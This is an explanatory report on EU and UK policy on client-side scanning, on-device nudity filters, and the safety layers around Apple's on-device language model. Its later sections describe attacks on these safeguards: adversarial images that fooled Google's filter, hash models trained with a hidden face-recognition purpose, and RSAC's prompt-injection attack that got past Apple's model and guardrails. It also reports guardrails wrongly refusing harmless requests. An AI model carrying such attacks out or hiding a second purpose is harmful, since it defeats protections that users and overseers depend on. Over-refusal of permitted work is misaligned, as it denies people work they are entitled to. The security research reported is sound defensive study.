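| Text | Who decides to scan | What the scan may look for | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, May 2022 | Authorities, by order to a service | Known images, new images, grooming | Included |
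| Parliament's position, November 2023 | Courts, by order against particular users or groups | Known and new images | Excluded |
| Council's mandate, November 2025 | Providers | The same as the interim rules of the time | No duty to scan |
| Interim regulation, July 2026 | Providers | Known images, new images, grooming | Excluded |

### What the interim regulation allows

Providers need an exemption even for voluntary scanning, because the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages. An interim regulation had provided one since August 2021, but Parliament refused to extend it in March 2026, and it expired on 3 April. Catherine de Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

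The two institutions agreed in July on a replacement that lasts until April 2028 (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) does not apply to messages "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be applied" exclude messages that an app is about to encrypt, even though those messages are still readable on the sender's phone. A provider therefore can't rely on the exemption to scan a message before encrypting it.

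Providers that scan unencrypted messages must use the least intrusive technology available, delete data about suspected abuse within 12 months, and publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology. A person must confirm new images and suspected grooming before the provider reports them. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan voluntarily, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

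### How firm the exclusion of encrypted messages is

The permanent regulation is still under negotiation in trilogues, talks between the Commission, the Council and Parliament. News reports say the negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note from 22 June, instead puts encrypted communications within the regulation's scope but adds that the regulation creates no obligation to decrypt messages or provide access to them. Under both accounts, nobody could force a provider to scan encrypted chats. An encrypted service could still have other duties, such as assessing the risk that abusers will use it.

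The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a companion note of the same date and title, confirms that neither side's mandate includes general detection orders. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that the two sides still disagree on whether services may scan all users voluntarily or must scan suspicious ones. A sixth trilogue at the end of September did not settle this (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

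In late November, Ireland, which now chairs the Council, proposed dropping the express protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a leaked document. The German Bar Association, quoted by Reuter, warns that this could allow client-side scanning. The change would permit such scanning without requiring it. A large messaging company could then choose to scan messages on the phone, and its users would have no more say than if a government had ordered it.

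By 1 December, 594 researchers had signed an open letter against the plans, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They argue that the detection tools are unreliable. The negotiators had scheduled another session for 8 December.

### The argument of *Bugs in our Pockets*

The best-known case against client-side scanning is *Bugs in our Pockets*, which fourteen security researchers released in October 2021 and published in a journal in 2024. Two of them, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, helped invent the cryptography that secures the web. *Bugs in our Pockets* concludes that no design gives the police substantial benefits without putting law-abiding people at undue risk.

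They argue first that knowledgeable offenders will evade the scan, whether it uses perceptual hashes or a classifier. The tests of NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA support this claim for hashes, and the attacks on Chrome's phishing filter support it for classifiers. But these tests measure what a capable attacker can do, and many offenders don't try to evade scans. The American tip line still receives millions of reports a year, mostly from services that openly scan. Still, scanning everybody's phone is harder to justify if the scan catches only careless offenders.

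Their second claim is that attackers can turn the scan against innocent people by planting pictures that match. Apple's answer was a second hash and a human reviewer. The EU's interim regulation provides less protection, because it requires human confirmation in advance only for new images and grooming. For matches with known images, it requires human oversight in general and refers to reporting "verified" suspicions, but it does not explicitly require a person to look at the picture first. This matters less on a server than it would on a phone, because attackers can't easily test a planted picture against a scan that runs on a server.

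The third claim is that scanning could expand beyond its original purpose. Abelson and colleagues write that only policy prevents a scanner for abuse images from being used to find other material that interests a government, and that only "the lack of a software update" prevents its use on voice, text or video. They expect courts to order the blocking of intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners to sue next. They also note that a 2020 EU resolution on encryption already mentioned terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse.

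The Commission asked for compulsory scanning of encrypted chats in 2022, but by 2026 none of the negotiating parties was formally asking for it. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Abelson and colleagues expect the pressure to grow after someone has built the scanner. The leaked Irish proposal also shows that governments can reopen a concession within months.

"Bugs in Our Pockets" calls client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", and says that countries which prohibit bulk interception must prohibit it too. The paper describes scanning as worse than a wiretap in one respect, because it can search files that a user has stored but never sent. The comparison with interception fits the Commission's detection orders well because the scanner reports to somebody else, but it doesn't fit a filter that only warns the phone's owner.

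### The replies from GCHQ and child protection groups

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ and its cyber security centre, replied in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, and thought better designs could fix many of the flaws critics had identified.

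They also objected that the debate had concentrated on offenders who exchange known images, which is only one kind of abuse. They describe a language model that runs entirely on the phone to protect children from grooming. If a conversation looks dangerous, the model warns the child, who can choose to report it. For known images, they propose that several child protection organisations control the list jointly, so that no single government could add to it. Those organisations, not the platform, would also review the matches.

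The objection to bulk interception mostly doesn't apply to the grooming filter, since nothing leaves the phone unless the child sends it. Abelson and colleagues could answer that an update might later make the filter report by itself, but an update could do the same to any program on a phone. The image filter is harder to defend because it reports people without their consent, and its safety depends on whether the organisations can tell what they are adding to the list.

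Child protection groups have mostly argued that detection is needed. Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, says the lack of political agreement has let protection fall behind as online abuse grows. It regretted that the Council had removed the detection duties, but noted that voluntary detection would become permanent. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which compiles Britain's list of known abuse images, wrote in November 2025 that matching against known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises the IWF's view.

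These groups have good evidence that abuse goes unreported without scanning. When the law first interrupted voluntary scanning, reports concerning EU countries fell by more than half. But that scanning ran on servers that could read the messages, so the drop doesn't show how well a scanner would work on phones whose owners can study it. Encryption also protects children. According to the preamble to the interim regulation, abuse victims need confidential communication with trusted adults, support organisations and lawyers.

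### Scanners with a hidden second purpose

Two experiments tested whether somebody could widen a scanner's purpose without anyone noticing. In the first, *Deep Perceptual Hashing Algorithms with Hidden Dual Purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and colleagues acted as the supplier of the hash model. They trained a neural network to recognise copies of listed images, as such a model should, and also the face of one chosen person.

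The model identified that person 67 percent of the time and was no worse at its official task. If its errors were independent across photos, it would miss all three of three photos of the person only about 4 percent of the time. The supplier can switch on the hidden function by getting just one image onto the list, and that image can look like ordinary illegal material.

An inspector who ran the usual tests on the model would find little wrong. Because it is not a general face recognition system, testing it on other people's faces would not reveal whose face it was trained to recognize.

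Hooda and colleagues (2024) studied the surveillance of places instead of people in *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning*. Their attacker wants to know who takes photographs at a particular location, and can add entries to the list but can't change the hash model. After the attacker corrupted 0.2 percent of the list, the scanner's surveillance rate was more than 30 percent.

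On a list of one million images, 0.2 percent is 2,000 entries. Getting that many past several independent organisations would be much harder than getting one past them, so the attack by a dishonest supplier seems the more worrying of the two. Hooda and colleagues also found that in most settings, a hash that better recognised altered copies of illegal images was also more useful for surveillance. This is probably because such a hash treats a wider range of similar pictures as the same, so each planted entry covers more views of a place. Designers who try to make evasion harder may therefore also make surveillance easier.

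The experiments show what is technically possible, but they don't provide evidence that a government or company has done it. In both, the attacker must also be able to see the matches, so a filter that reports to nobody would be useless for this purpose.

### Secrecy and accountability

Letting outsiders inspect the filter conflicts with the secrecy that protects it. If the provider published the list of codes, abusers could check which of their pictures were on it, and attackers could use the codes as targets for forced matches. If it published the hash model, attackers would get white-box access. If it published neither, users would have to trust its account of what the filter looks for. Abelson and colleagues add that phone operating systems are so opaque that it is hard to verify that a scanner targets only clearly illegal material.

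The model has to be on the phone, and such models tend to leak. An outsider extracted NeuralHash within two weeks of Apple announcing its plan, and PhotoDNA has leaked too. Keeping an on-device model secret therefore makes the provider less accountable and gives it little lasting protection. The list can stay hidden much longer, so it is more useful to ask how much a provider can prove about a list that nobody may read.

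Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) worked on that problem in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*. They designed cryptographic protocols for three kinds of proof:

- that outside groups have approved the hidden list
- that a particular lawful picture is not on it
- that users will eventually learn if a false match has exposed their content.

The first proof would let anyone check that the groups had approved the list in use, a check that Apple's plan left to auditors. It does not show that the groups judged the pictures correctly, and it would not stop groups that had agreed to cooperate with a government.

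The second proof partly addresses the planted images that Prokos and colleagues described. If an illegal-looking image has exactly the same code as a political picture, the provider can't prove that the political picture is not on the list. But this helps only if someone suspects that picture and asks about it. The provider also can't answer questions about every picture people submit, because abusers could then test their own collections against the list, so somebody has to choose which pictures get a proof.

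The proofs are of little use against a hash model with a hidden purpose, because an outsider would need to guess whose face the model had learned and ask about photographs of that person. Proofs about the list also don't show that the phone runs the published software. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer acknowledge that technology alone can't fully resolve doubts about the list or the implementation.

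The EU's draft relies on institutions more than on cryptography. A new EU Centre would supply the databases for detection, and a committee of experts without conflicts of interest would advise it on which technologies providers may use. Parliament would appoint a non-voting independent expert to the centre's management board. These bodies can examine a secret filter without publishing it, an advantage over public inspection. But everyone else has to trust them, and the face recognition experiment suggests that even honest experts could miss a hidden function unless they controlled how the supplier trained the model.

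The interim regulation takes the more modest step of making providers publish their false positives, with the first reports due in early 2027. These will show how often providers believe their filters flagged material wrongly, but the regulation does not require an estimate of how much abuse the filters missed.

### Known images and new ones

The proofs by Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer all concern a list of known images. A classifier that judges new images has no such list. Outsiders could examine its weights and test it on sample pictures, but they would have no list of entries from which to prove that it ignores a certain political symbol or face.

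Accuracy is also harder to establish for new images. In her Internet Policy Review opinion article, Vera Wilde compares matching known images to marking an exam with an answer sheet. Analysts have already confirmed what each listed picture shows, so a tester can count the copies that a hash misses. Wilde argues that no answer sheet can exist for material nobody has seen, and that the accuracy of a search for it "cannot, even in principle, be established beforehand". She recommends that the law treat the two kinds of detection separately.

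That goes too far, because a tester can measure a classifier's false alarms on any large collection of innocent photographs and can estimate its misses using confirmed abuse images that the developers kept out of its training. The estimate of misses is less reliable, because future images may differ from past ones and offenders may alter theirs on purpose. Wilde is right that the Commission's draft ignores the difference. The draft sets separate conditions for known images, new images and grooming according to how intrusive each search is, but it applies the same requirement to all three, that the technology be "sufficiently reliable".

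A classifier can find children whose abuse nobody has reported, but it can also make mistakes like Google's in San Francisco. If legislators allow only searches for known images, they give up the chance to find these children, but the filter makes fewer such mistakes and outsiders can partly verify it.

In late November 2026, the negotiators disagreed about what the searches should cover. Parliament's team wanted to allow searches only for known images, a narrower position than in 2023. According to a German diplomatic cable that the anoni.net community summarises, at least nine governments also wanted to include new images and grooming, and France and Hungary insisted on including grooming. Several others supported searches for known and new images, and some wanted only known images. If the talks fail, the interim regulation will continue to allow voluntary searches of unencrypted messages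 for all three until 3 April 2028.

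## Nudity filters on phones and the British plan to require them

Unlike the filters the European Commission proposed, the nudity filters already on Android phones and iPhones don't report users to anyone. They blur a picture, warn the user and usually let them view it anyway. In 2026 the British government decided that a warning was too weak and promised a law requiring phones to block nude images for everyone who has not proved they are an adult.

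### What Google and Apple check

In November 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android system service that apps can use to classify images. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it runs only when an app calls it. Google Messages uses SafetyCore for its "sensitive content warnings". When a picture or video that may contain nudity arrives, Messages blurs it and offers the recipient advice and a button to block the sender. It also warns users before they send or forward such a picture. Google says the phone does all the checking and sends neither the picture nor the result to Google's servers. Google also says the filter sometimes flags harmless pictures and misses nude ones.

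The warnings are off by default for adults and on by default for teenagers who manage their own accounts, who can turn them off. Children whose parents supervise their accounts can't turn them off or uninstall SafetyCore, according to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, but they can still tap through a warning to view or send the picture.

Apple's equivalent for children, Communication Safety, first checked only images in the Messages app, according to TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024). It now also covers FaceTime calls, shared albums, files sent between nearby devices, and photos a child chooses to share in some third-party apps. It is on by default for everyone under 18. Apple (2026) announced in June that the feature would also act on gore and violence. Teenagers can view a blurred picture after several warnings.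 Children under 13 need a parent to enter a passcode first, if their parents have set one.

Apple says it receives neither the picture nor any sign that the filter detected nudity. However, if the filter detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call, the child can choose to report the sender, which sends the picture to Apple. Apple may then pass it to the police. Levy and Robinson had proposed much the same arrangement for grooming, with a private warning to the child and a report only if the child wants one.

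Apple's original plan, proposed in 2021, was less private. It would have let parents of children under 13 receive a notification when their child sent or received a sexual image. The warning would therefore have also been a report to a parent, though not to the police. Apple's current description has no such alert, and the phone instead prompts the child to message a parent.

Both filters cover only part of the phone. Apple offers its detector to other developers, but using it is optional. Google may be preparing something similar. Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (2026) describes unfinished code that would let apps request a nudity check when a user selects a photo through Android's standard menu. Google has not released the feature, and users could avoid the check by sharing the photo another way.

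### Three blurred pictures

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) report that they recovered SafetyCore's model from a phone and used it to alter three harmless pictures. Google Messages blurred all three and warned that they might contain nudity. Because the pictures fooled the real app, the test is more convincing than one run only on a copy of the model.

They say the reverse also works, so an altered explicit picture would arrive without a blur, but they show no example for ethical reasons. They give no success rate for either kind of attack, so the three pictures could be all they tried or the best of many.

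All three work for Skyld, a French company that sells protection for AI models on customers' devices, so they have a commercial interest in making unprotected models look dangerous. They write that an attacker can bypass the filter completely, whatever the picture, because every Android device has the same model, but three forced matches can't establish that. Evasion plausibly works too, since it did against Chrome's image classifier. But Guyomard and colleagues acknowledge that an altered picture may stop working when Google updates the model.

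They also tried to use the model to reconstruct the kind of images Google had trained it on, and failed. They suggest this was because the training images were too varied. The failure is mildly reassuring for the people in those images, though another attempt might succeed.

Google does not appear to have replied publicly. It has since extended the warnings from images to videos, but doesn't seem to have said whether it also replaced the image model. Apple does not hide all its models either. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files from Apple's systems, though that count does not show whether they include the nudity filter.

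### What a failure costs when the filter only warns

SafetyCore belongs in the top left cell of the first table in this reference, where attackers know the weights and can see the verdict. This is the most exposed a filter can be, yet attackers gain little from it. Someone who sends strangers unwanted nude photographs could alter a picture so that it arrives unblurred, and the recipient would see what they would have seen without a filter. This harms the recipient, especially a child, but a sender can do the same with much less work by using an app that has no filter. A forced match, in which the filter blurs a harmless picture, does even less damage because the recipient can tap the picture to see it.

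In return, users can have a picture checked without showing it to anyone. Backups can still expose it, as they did in the San Francisco case. Bergmann (2026) recalls in *Großbritannien* that early in 2025 Apple stopped offering its fully encrypted iCloud storage to new British customers because it did not want to build a backdoor for the government. Apple can therefore read the photos those customers store in iCloud, even though its nudity filter never sends Apple any photos.

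On present evidence, running the filters on the device is a good trade for users. The privacy gain is large, and Skyld's attack removes only part of a protection that users would not otherwise have. It is less clear how much the warnings protect children, because neither company's description includes figures on how many children heed them.

### A phone that blocks

In August 2025 the Finnish company HMD, which makes Nokia phones, launched the Fuse, a children's phone that blocks nudity outright, in Britain (*World-first new smartphone designed for children blocks nude content*, 2025). Its filter, HarmBlock, comes from the British company SafeToNet and is part of the operating system. It checks the camera and the screen in every app, works offline, and according to HMD sends no photos, videos or browsing history off the phone. The phone does share the child's location, which parents can track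 every 24 seconds.

TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* reports that HarmBlock takes a snapshot of the screen every six or seven seconds. When it detects nudity, it blocks the whole screen and closes any communication app, which ends a video call or livestream. TechRadar's reporter tried it at the launch and found it acted within seconds. HarmBlock examines far more of what a child does on the phone than SafetyCore, which checks only what an app submits. The child's privacy depends on the snapshots staying on the phone, as SafeToNet promises they do.

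SafeToNet's founder, Richard Pursey, said at the launch that the filter had "zero loopholes" and that nobody could trick it. But in *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content*, the company acknowledges that HarmBlock blocks some safe content and misses some harmful content. HMD's *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?* gives an accuracy of "up to 95%", based on SafeToNet's own tests.

Parents can learn little from that figure because it is an average over explicit and neutral pictures. A filter that checks the screen every six or seven seconds makes about 550 decisions an hour. If 5 percent were wrong, it would make about 28 mistakes an hour, too many for a child to put up with, so the error rate on ordinary screens is presumably much lower. The rate at which HarmBlock misses nudity could be higher or lower than 5 percent.

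The evidence also doesn't support the claim that nobody can get around the filter. HMD's *Can the HarmBlock AI be removed or circumvented?* says that users cannot uninstall HarmBlock or bypass it with a VPN, a service that reroutes a device's internet traffic. But a VPN would not be expected to defeat a filter that reads the screen, because it changes only how the picture reaches the phone. The Independent reports that a parent can lift the restrictions through an app. HarmBlock's source code is not public, which makes it hard for outsiders to test the stronger claims.

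### The June ultimatum

In December 2025 the British government set a goal of making it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to act. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* calls for phones and tablets, including those people already own, to block nudity by default across the whole device and to let only users who prove they are adults lift the block. If the companies refused, the government would legislate, with fines and, as a last resort, possible criminal liability for executives.

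The government's main reason was that existing filters don't cover the camera, search or most messaging apps, so children can still take, save and share nude pictures. It also objected that companies often leave the protections switched off, and that they blur pictures instead of blocking them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) supported the plan. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said its analysts see an "alarming amount" of abuse material that children produced because someone groomed, coerced or manipulated them. A filter on the camera could prevent such pictures from being taken, which no server-side filter can do.

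Ministers relied heavily on one IWF figure but quoted it inconsistently. In June the government said that 91 percent of abuse reports in 2024 contained material made by children themselves. In September the culture secretary told Parliament that 91 percent of the images were self-generated. The claims differ because one report can cover many images. Neither figure shows how many of the images came from phones, and the plan would not cover laptops.

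The government also said that companies must introduce the filters "without threatening privacy or collecting any data". A filter can come close to meeting that requirement, as SafetyCore does, but an age check is harder to do privately because users have to give someone evidence of their age. Apple already checks the ages of iPhone users in Britain and turns on its safety features for anyone it has not verified as over 18. Depending on the country, the evidence may be a government ID or payment information, according to Malwarebytes' *Children’s phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026). Malwarebytes adds that executives who face personal liability will want records of what their filter did. If so, the threat of prosecution would push companies to collect data.

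### Why the companies' offers fell short

On 8 September the government rejected the companies' offer. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary said Apple and Google had made "significant commitments", including operating system changes that would make it harder for children to share nude images, and had made progress on blocking pictures on children's devices instead of blurring them. But she judged that this did not match the scale of the problem, and committed the government to a law. She also promised to require the apps that children use to keep nudity out.

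The next day the UK government, by then led by Andy Burnham, set out three principles for the law in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*. Phones must block nude images in every feature and app for anyone under 18. The filter must be on without parents having to do anything. Only adults who pass a robust age check should be able to take, view or send nude images. The government gave no date for the bill and said it would reconsider whether the bill was needed if the companies solved the problem themselves.

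It also cited the growth of sexual extortion, in which somebody threatens to publish a child's pictures unless the child pays or sends more. An IWF service that helps children get their pictures taken down received 19 such reports in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Greater awareness of the service may explain part of the rise.

Apple said it had shared plans to strengthen Communication Safety further, and Google said it was "pleased to have made progress", according to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*. Both companies had told ministers that the filters might block ordinary pictures, such as holiday photos or a picture for a doctor. The San Francisco father took his photos for a doctor. If his phone had blocked them, he would have suffered much less harm than Google caused him, but he would have had to prove his age before sending them. A 16-year-old with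 the same need could not have sent them at all. If the filter had only shown a warning, both could have sent the photos anyway.

Signal, the encrypted messaging service, had attacked the plan on the day of the ultimatum. In *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026) it called the promise to keep the scanning on the phone "cold comfort", because governments would decide what the filter detected, "nudity today and political speech tomorrow". It also predicted that such tools would come to report people automatically. These general arguments against client-side scanning apply less directly here than to the EU's detection orders, because a filter that only blocks can censor but can't report anyone unless somebody changes it. Signal's other objection, that people would have to prove their age or accept scanning simply to communicate, follows from the plan as the government described it and doesn't depend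 on a prediction.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called client-side scanning "the least evil approach" but said it would still create an infrastructure for scanning messages.

### Ofcom's limits and a filter for adults

Britain's Online Safety Act mostly regulates services. Campaigners had asked the regulator, Ofcom, to require scanning on phones, but on 16 November it said it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices" (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Its new rules instead make large platforms look for known and new CSAM in content that users share publicly. In encrypted services, platforms may judge a group by its profile picture, description or coded terms. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

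Ofcom's statement does not rule out compulsory scanning of private messages. Section 121 of the Act lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, even in private messages. The accuracy standards for accreditation took effect only in September 2026, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool has passed. Britain has not yet used this power, which resembles the detection orders that EU negotiators have given up.

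The new rules also require platforms to permanently ban adults who share CSAM. Ofcom allows for exceptions because somebody might send CSAM to get the recipient into trouble, an attack that Abelson and colleagues warned about. The exceptions may include people who promptly report unwanted images.

The day before Ofcom's announcement, Bergmann summarised an Observer report about a campaign that goes further than the government. Its leaders are the Conservative peer John Nash and the Labour MP Jess Phillips, who resigned as safeguarding minister in May and accused the government of hesitating over protections on devices. They want every phone and tablet to detect and block child abuse images, whatever the user's age. The filter would obscure the images before they appeared on the screen, and stop people from creating or livestreaming them. Existing phones would get it through a compulsory update.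 If the government does not adopt the proposal, Nash plans to put it forward as an amendment to a national security bill. The House of Lords has rejected similar amendments from him.

The campaigners cite the IWF's figures for 2025. The IWF confirmed more than 312,000 reports containing abuse material that year, 7 percent more than in 2024, and the number of AI-generated abuse videos it found rose from 13 to about 3,440. New AI videos are not on any list of known images, so the filter would need a classifier to detect them.

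The campaign has not specified how accurate the filter must be or what should happen after a false alarm. Bergmann compares this with German police figures showing that nearly half of about 206,000 tips from the United States in 2024 described nothing criminal under German law. The figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of filters, since a filter can correctly identify a picture that is legal in Germany.

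### Who would want to defeat these filters

Each step from a voluntary warning to a compulsory block changes who has a reason to defeat the filter.

| Filter | Whom it covers | Who can get past it with permission | Who would want to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's and Apple's warnings for adults | Adults who turn them on | The user | A sender of unwanted pictures |
| Google's and Apple's warnings for children | Under-18s, by default | Usually the child; with Apple, a parent if the child is under 13 and the parent has set a passcode | The same senders, curious children, and abusers who coach a child |
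| HMD Fuse | Children whose parents buy the phone | A parent | The same people |
| British government's plan | Everyone not verified as an adult | An adult who passes an age check | The same people, and adults who refuse the check |
| Nash and Phillips's proposal | Everyone | Nobody | Anyone who wants abuse images |

An adult who turns on a nudity warning has no reason to bypass it, so the only adversary is the sender, who can act on the recipient's phone only through the picture. But a teenager who wants to see or send nude pictures has the phone in hand, and doesn't need white-box access to get around the filter. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, pointed out that children could easily use devices registered to adults. Britain has already seen a similar workaround, a surge in VPN use when the Online Safety Act made adult websites check ages, according to TechSpot's *Signal attacks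 UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026).

An abuser who has won or forced a child's cooperation is more dangerous, because they can tell the child to tap through a warning. A filter that only warns is therefore weakest in the cases the government cares about most. This is the best argument for blocking images instead, and for extending the filter to the camera. An abuser can study the filter on another phone, as a fraudster can, but Skyld's result would be of limited use because Guyomard and colleagues altered finished pictures before sending them, which nobody can do to a photograph the child has not yet taken.

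The abuser would probably try to move the child to another app or device. Malwarebytes notes that many grooming and extortion cases begin in apps that the phones' built-in filters don't cover. A filter for the whole device would cover those apps, but the child could still use a second device. But each extra step gives a frightened child more time to stop or tell someone, and not every abuser will persist. Nobody has measured how many pictures a compulsory filter would prevent.

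Making the filter compulsory for adults could weaken it for children. Adults who refuse to prove their age would be a new kind of adversary, with no wish to harm anyone. If millions of them disliked the age check, many more people would look for ways around the filter and share what they found. Children and abusers could use the same methods, since every phone of a given kind has the same filter.

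The campaign's filter would have to withstand the phone owners most determined to defeat it. They want the images it blocks, face prison if caught, and cannot switch it off by proving their age. Apple's 2021 plan hid the result of its scan from the phone's owner, but a filter that obscures an image before it appears has to reveal its result. Offenders could therefore test pictures at home to learn which ones get through, without any risk, because the filter would report to nobody. The government could discourage this by making phones report what they block, but Britain would then have the scanner that EU governments failed to agree on.

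## Filters for language models that run on the device

A nudity filter checks existing pictures, but a phone that runs its own language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, also has to check text it is about to write. The owner may ask for something harmful, or the model may produce something offensive on its own. A stranger may also attempt prompt injection by planting instructions in an email or web page that the model reads.

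### The layers around Apple's model

Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features for tasks such as rewriting and summarising text, combines several layers of filtering. It relies on a language model with about 3 billion weights, which Apple builds into its operating systems and has let other companies' apps use since 2025. In June 2026 Apple announced a larger model for its most capable devices, with 20 billion weights, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. More demanding requests go to Apple's servers.

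The first layer is the model's own training. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, describes a list of 6 categories and 58 subcategories of sensitive content, including hate speech, controversial topics and stereotypes. Apple trains the model to handle such content carefully, and adds more safety examples when it adapts the model to a particular feature. Training makes a refusal likely but can't guarantee one, because the model still generates each answer word by word and no fixed rule forbids any word.

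App developers can add written instructions, for example telling the model to respond kindly to upsetting messages. In their talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, Apple employees Kery and Chu (2025) explain that Apple trained the model to obey these instructions over whatever the user types. They recommend using them but concede that they are "not bulletproof". Apple has also used such instructions in its own features. Willison (2024), a software developer, commented on a set of them found in a test version of macOS. One was for an image safety filter, and Willison predicted that people would easily trick it.

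Word rules form another layer. When Apple discovers a problem in a released model, it may add related terms to an "overrides list" while it improves the model. A slur in a prompt might then trigger a warning or stop the phone from making a custom emoji. Apple can change a list much faster than it can retrain a model, but the list covers only the terms Apple has added.

The last layer consists of guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Apple (2025) says it designed them "to intercept harmful prompts". According to Kery and Chu, Apple's guardrails also check the model's answers, so they can stop a harmful answer even if the prompt got past the first check.

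Kery and Chu give the example of a diary app whose user types that the day was rough. The guardrails check the input, which includes both the developer's instructions and the user's words. They then check the model's reply. If either check fails, the app gets an error and the developer decides what to tell the user.

The guardrails can block a request, and the model can independently refuse it because of its training. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer who had turned off the guardrails found that the model still refused to summarise some political and technology news.

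Kery and Chu compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes must all line up for something harmful to get through. Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one harmful request in a thousand, gets past all three. But an attacker chooses the requests and can keep trying until one gets through. Extra layers also cause more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly stops 2 percent of harmless requests, and the mistakes are again unrelated, together they stop 1 − 0.98³, or nearly 6 percent.

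In an early test in June 2025, the security company CyCraft attacked Apple's on-device model. CyCraft's *A First Look* reports that Apple's defences blocked most of the attempts and that only a few of the outputs might have been useful to an attacker.

### Harmless requests that the guardrails blocked

Developers who tried Apple's test versions in 2025 complained of frequent false alarms. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, another thread on Apple's forum, a developer working on camping-related uses said the guardrails blocked more than half of the prompts, even ones about purifying water. Another found that the model would not name the capital of France but answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. This developer guessed that the names of real countries had triggered a rule about politics, and reported that the next test version answered normally. People with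 problems are the most likely to post in such a thread, so these complaints don't establish how often the guardrails were wrong overall.

An Apple employee apologised, said the company was working to reduce false alarms, and pointed developers to a more permissive mode for tasks such as summarising news. The employee also asked them to send in harmless prompts that the guardrails had blocked. A company that filters on its own servers can look for such mistakes in its logs. Apple doesn't receive the prompts, so it has to rely on its own tests and on what people choose to report.

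One developer's personal journal triggered the guardrails because it discussed a violent crime against a friend. The model ran locally, so the journal could stay on the device, but the filter still prevented the developer from using the model on it.

Running a model locally does not by itself guarantee privacy. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, point out that a local meeting assistant can still infer new facts by combining calendar entries, emails and drafts. They rated four systems: Apple's local models, Apple's private cloud, Google's Gemini Nano and Microsoft's Recall, which keeps searchable snapshots of the screen. On a scale from 0 to 3, all four scored only 1 both for limiting the data they use and for keeping information from different contexts apart. Chung and Badhe based the scores on the companies' public documentation,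 not on tests of the products.

### The rule files of July 2025

In July 2025 the developer BlueFalconHD published *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, a set of readable rule files from Apple's filters, including the overrides. Apple had encrypted the files, but a phone has to decrypt its rules before it can apply them, so it needs access to the key. Apple's 2021 plan for checking photos avoided this problem by keeping the secret multiplier on Apple's servers and finishing the comparison there. A filter for a local language model can't work that way without sending Apple something about the conversation.

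The files gave outsiders white-box access to one layer of the filtering. They contained rules but not the guard models' weights, so they don't show how those models would classify a sentence that contains no listed word.

Apple lost little from the publication, because a device owner who gets around a word rule mostly gets text they asked for. The publication also let outsiders see some of what Apple had chosen to block.

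In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the website Tildes, one commenter asked whether Apple used the files to "mark and report illegal content" on people's devices, then posted a correction after another user explained that the files belonged to the assistant. Apple's public descriptions of these filters mention blocking and warnings, but no reports to anyone.

### RSAC's 76 successes in 100 trials

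In April 2026 researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, reported a prompt injection attack that got past both the training of Apple's model and the filters around it. The attack combined two techniques, one aimed at the model and one at the filters. According to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, it succeeded in 76 of 100 trials with random prompts. With only 100 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 67 and 83 percent.

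In RSAC's published example, the model swore at the user, which is unpleasant but not dangerous. RSAC warned that an attacker might also be able to reach data available to a vulnerable app, such as fitness records or family videos, but gave no example. It had seen no evidence that criminals were using the attack.

RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using vulnerable apps. The range is wide mostly because RSAC started from the number of reviews in Apple's App Store and assumed that between 0.5 and 5 percent of customers write one.

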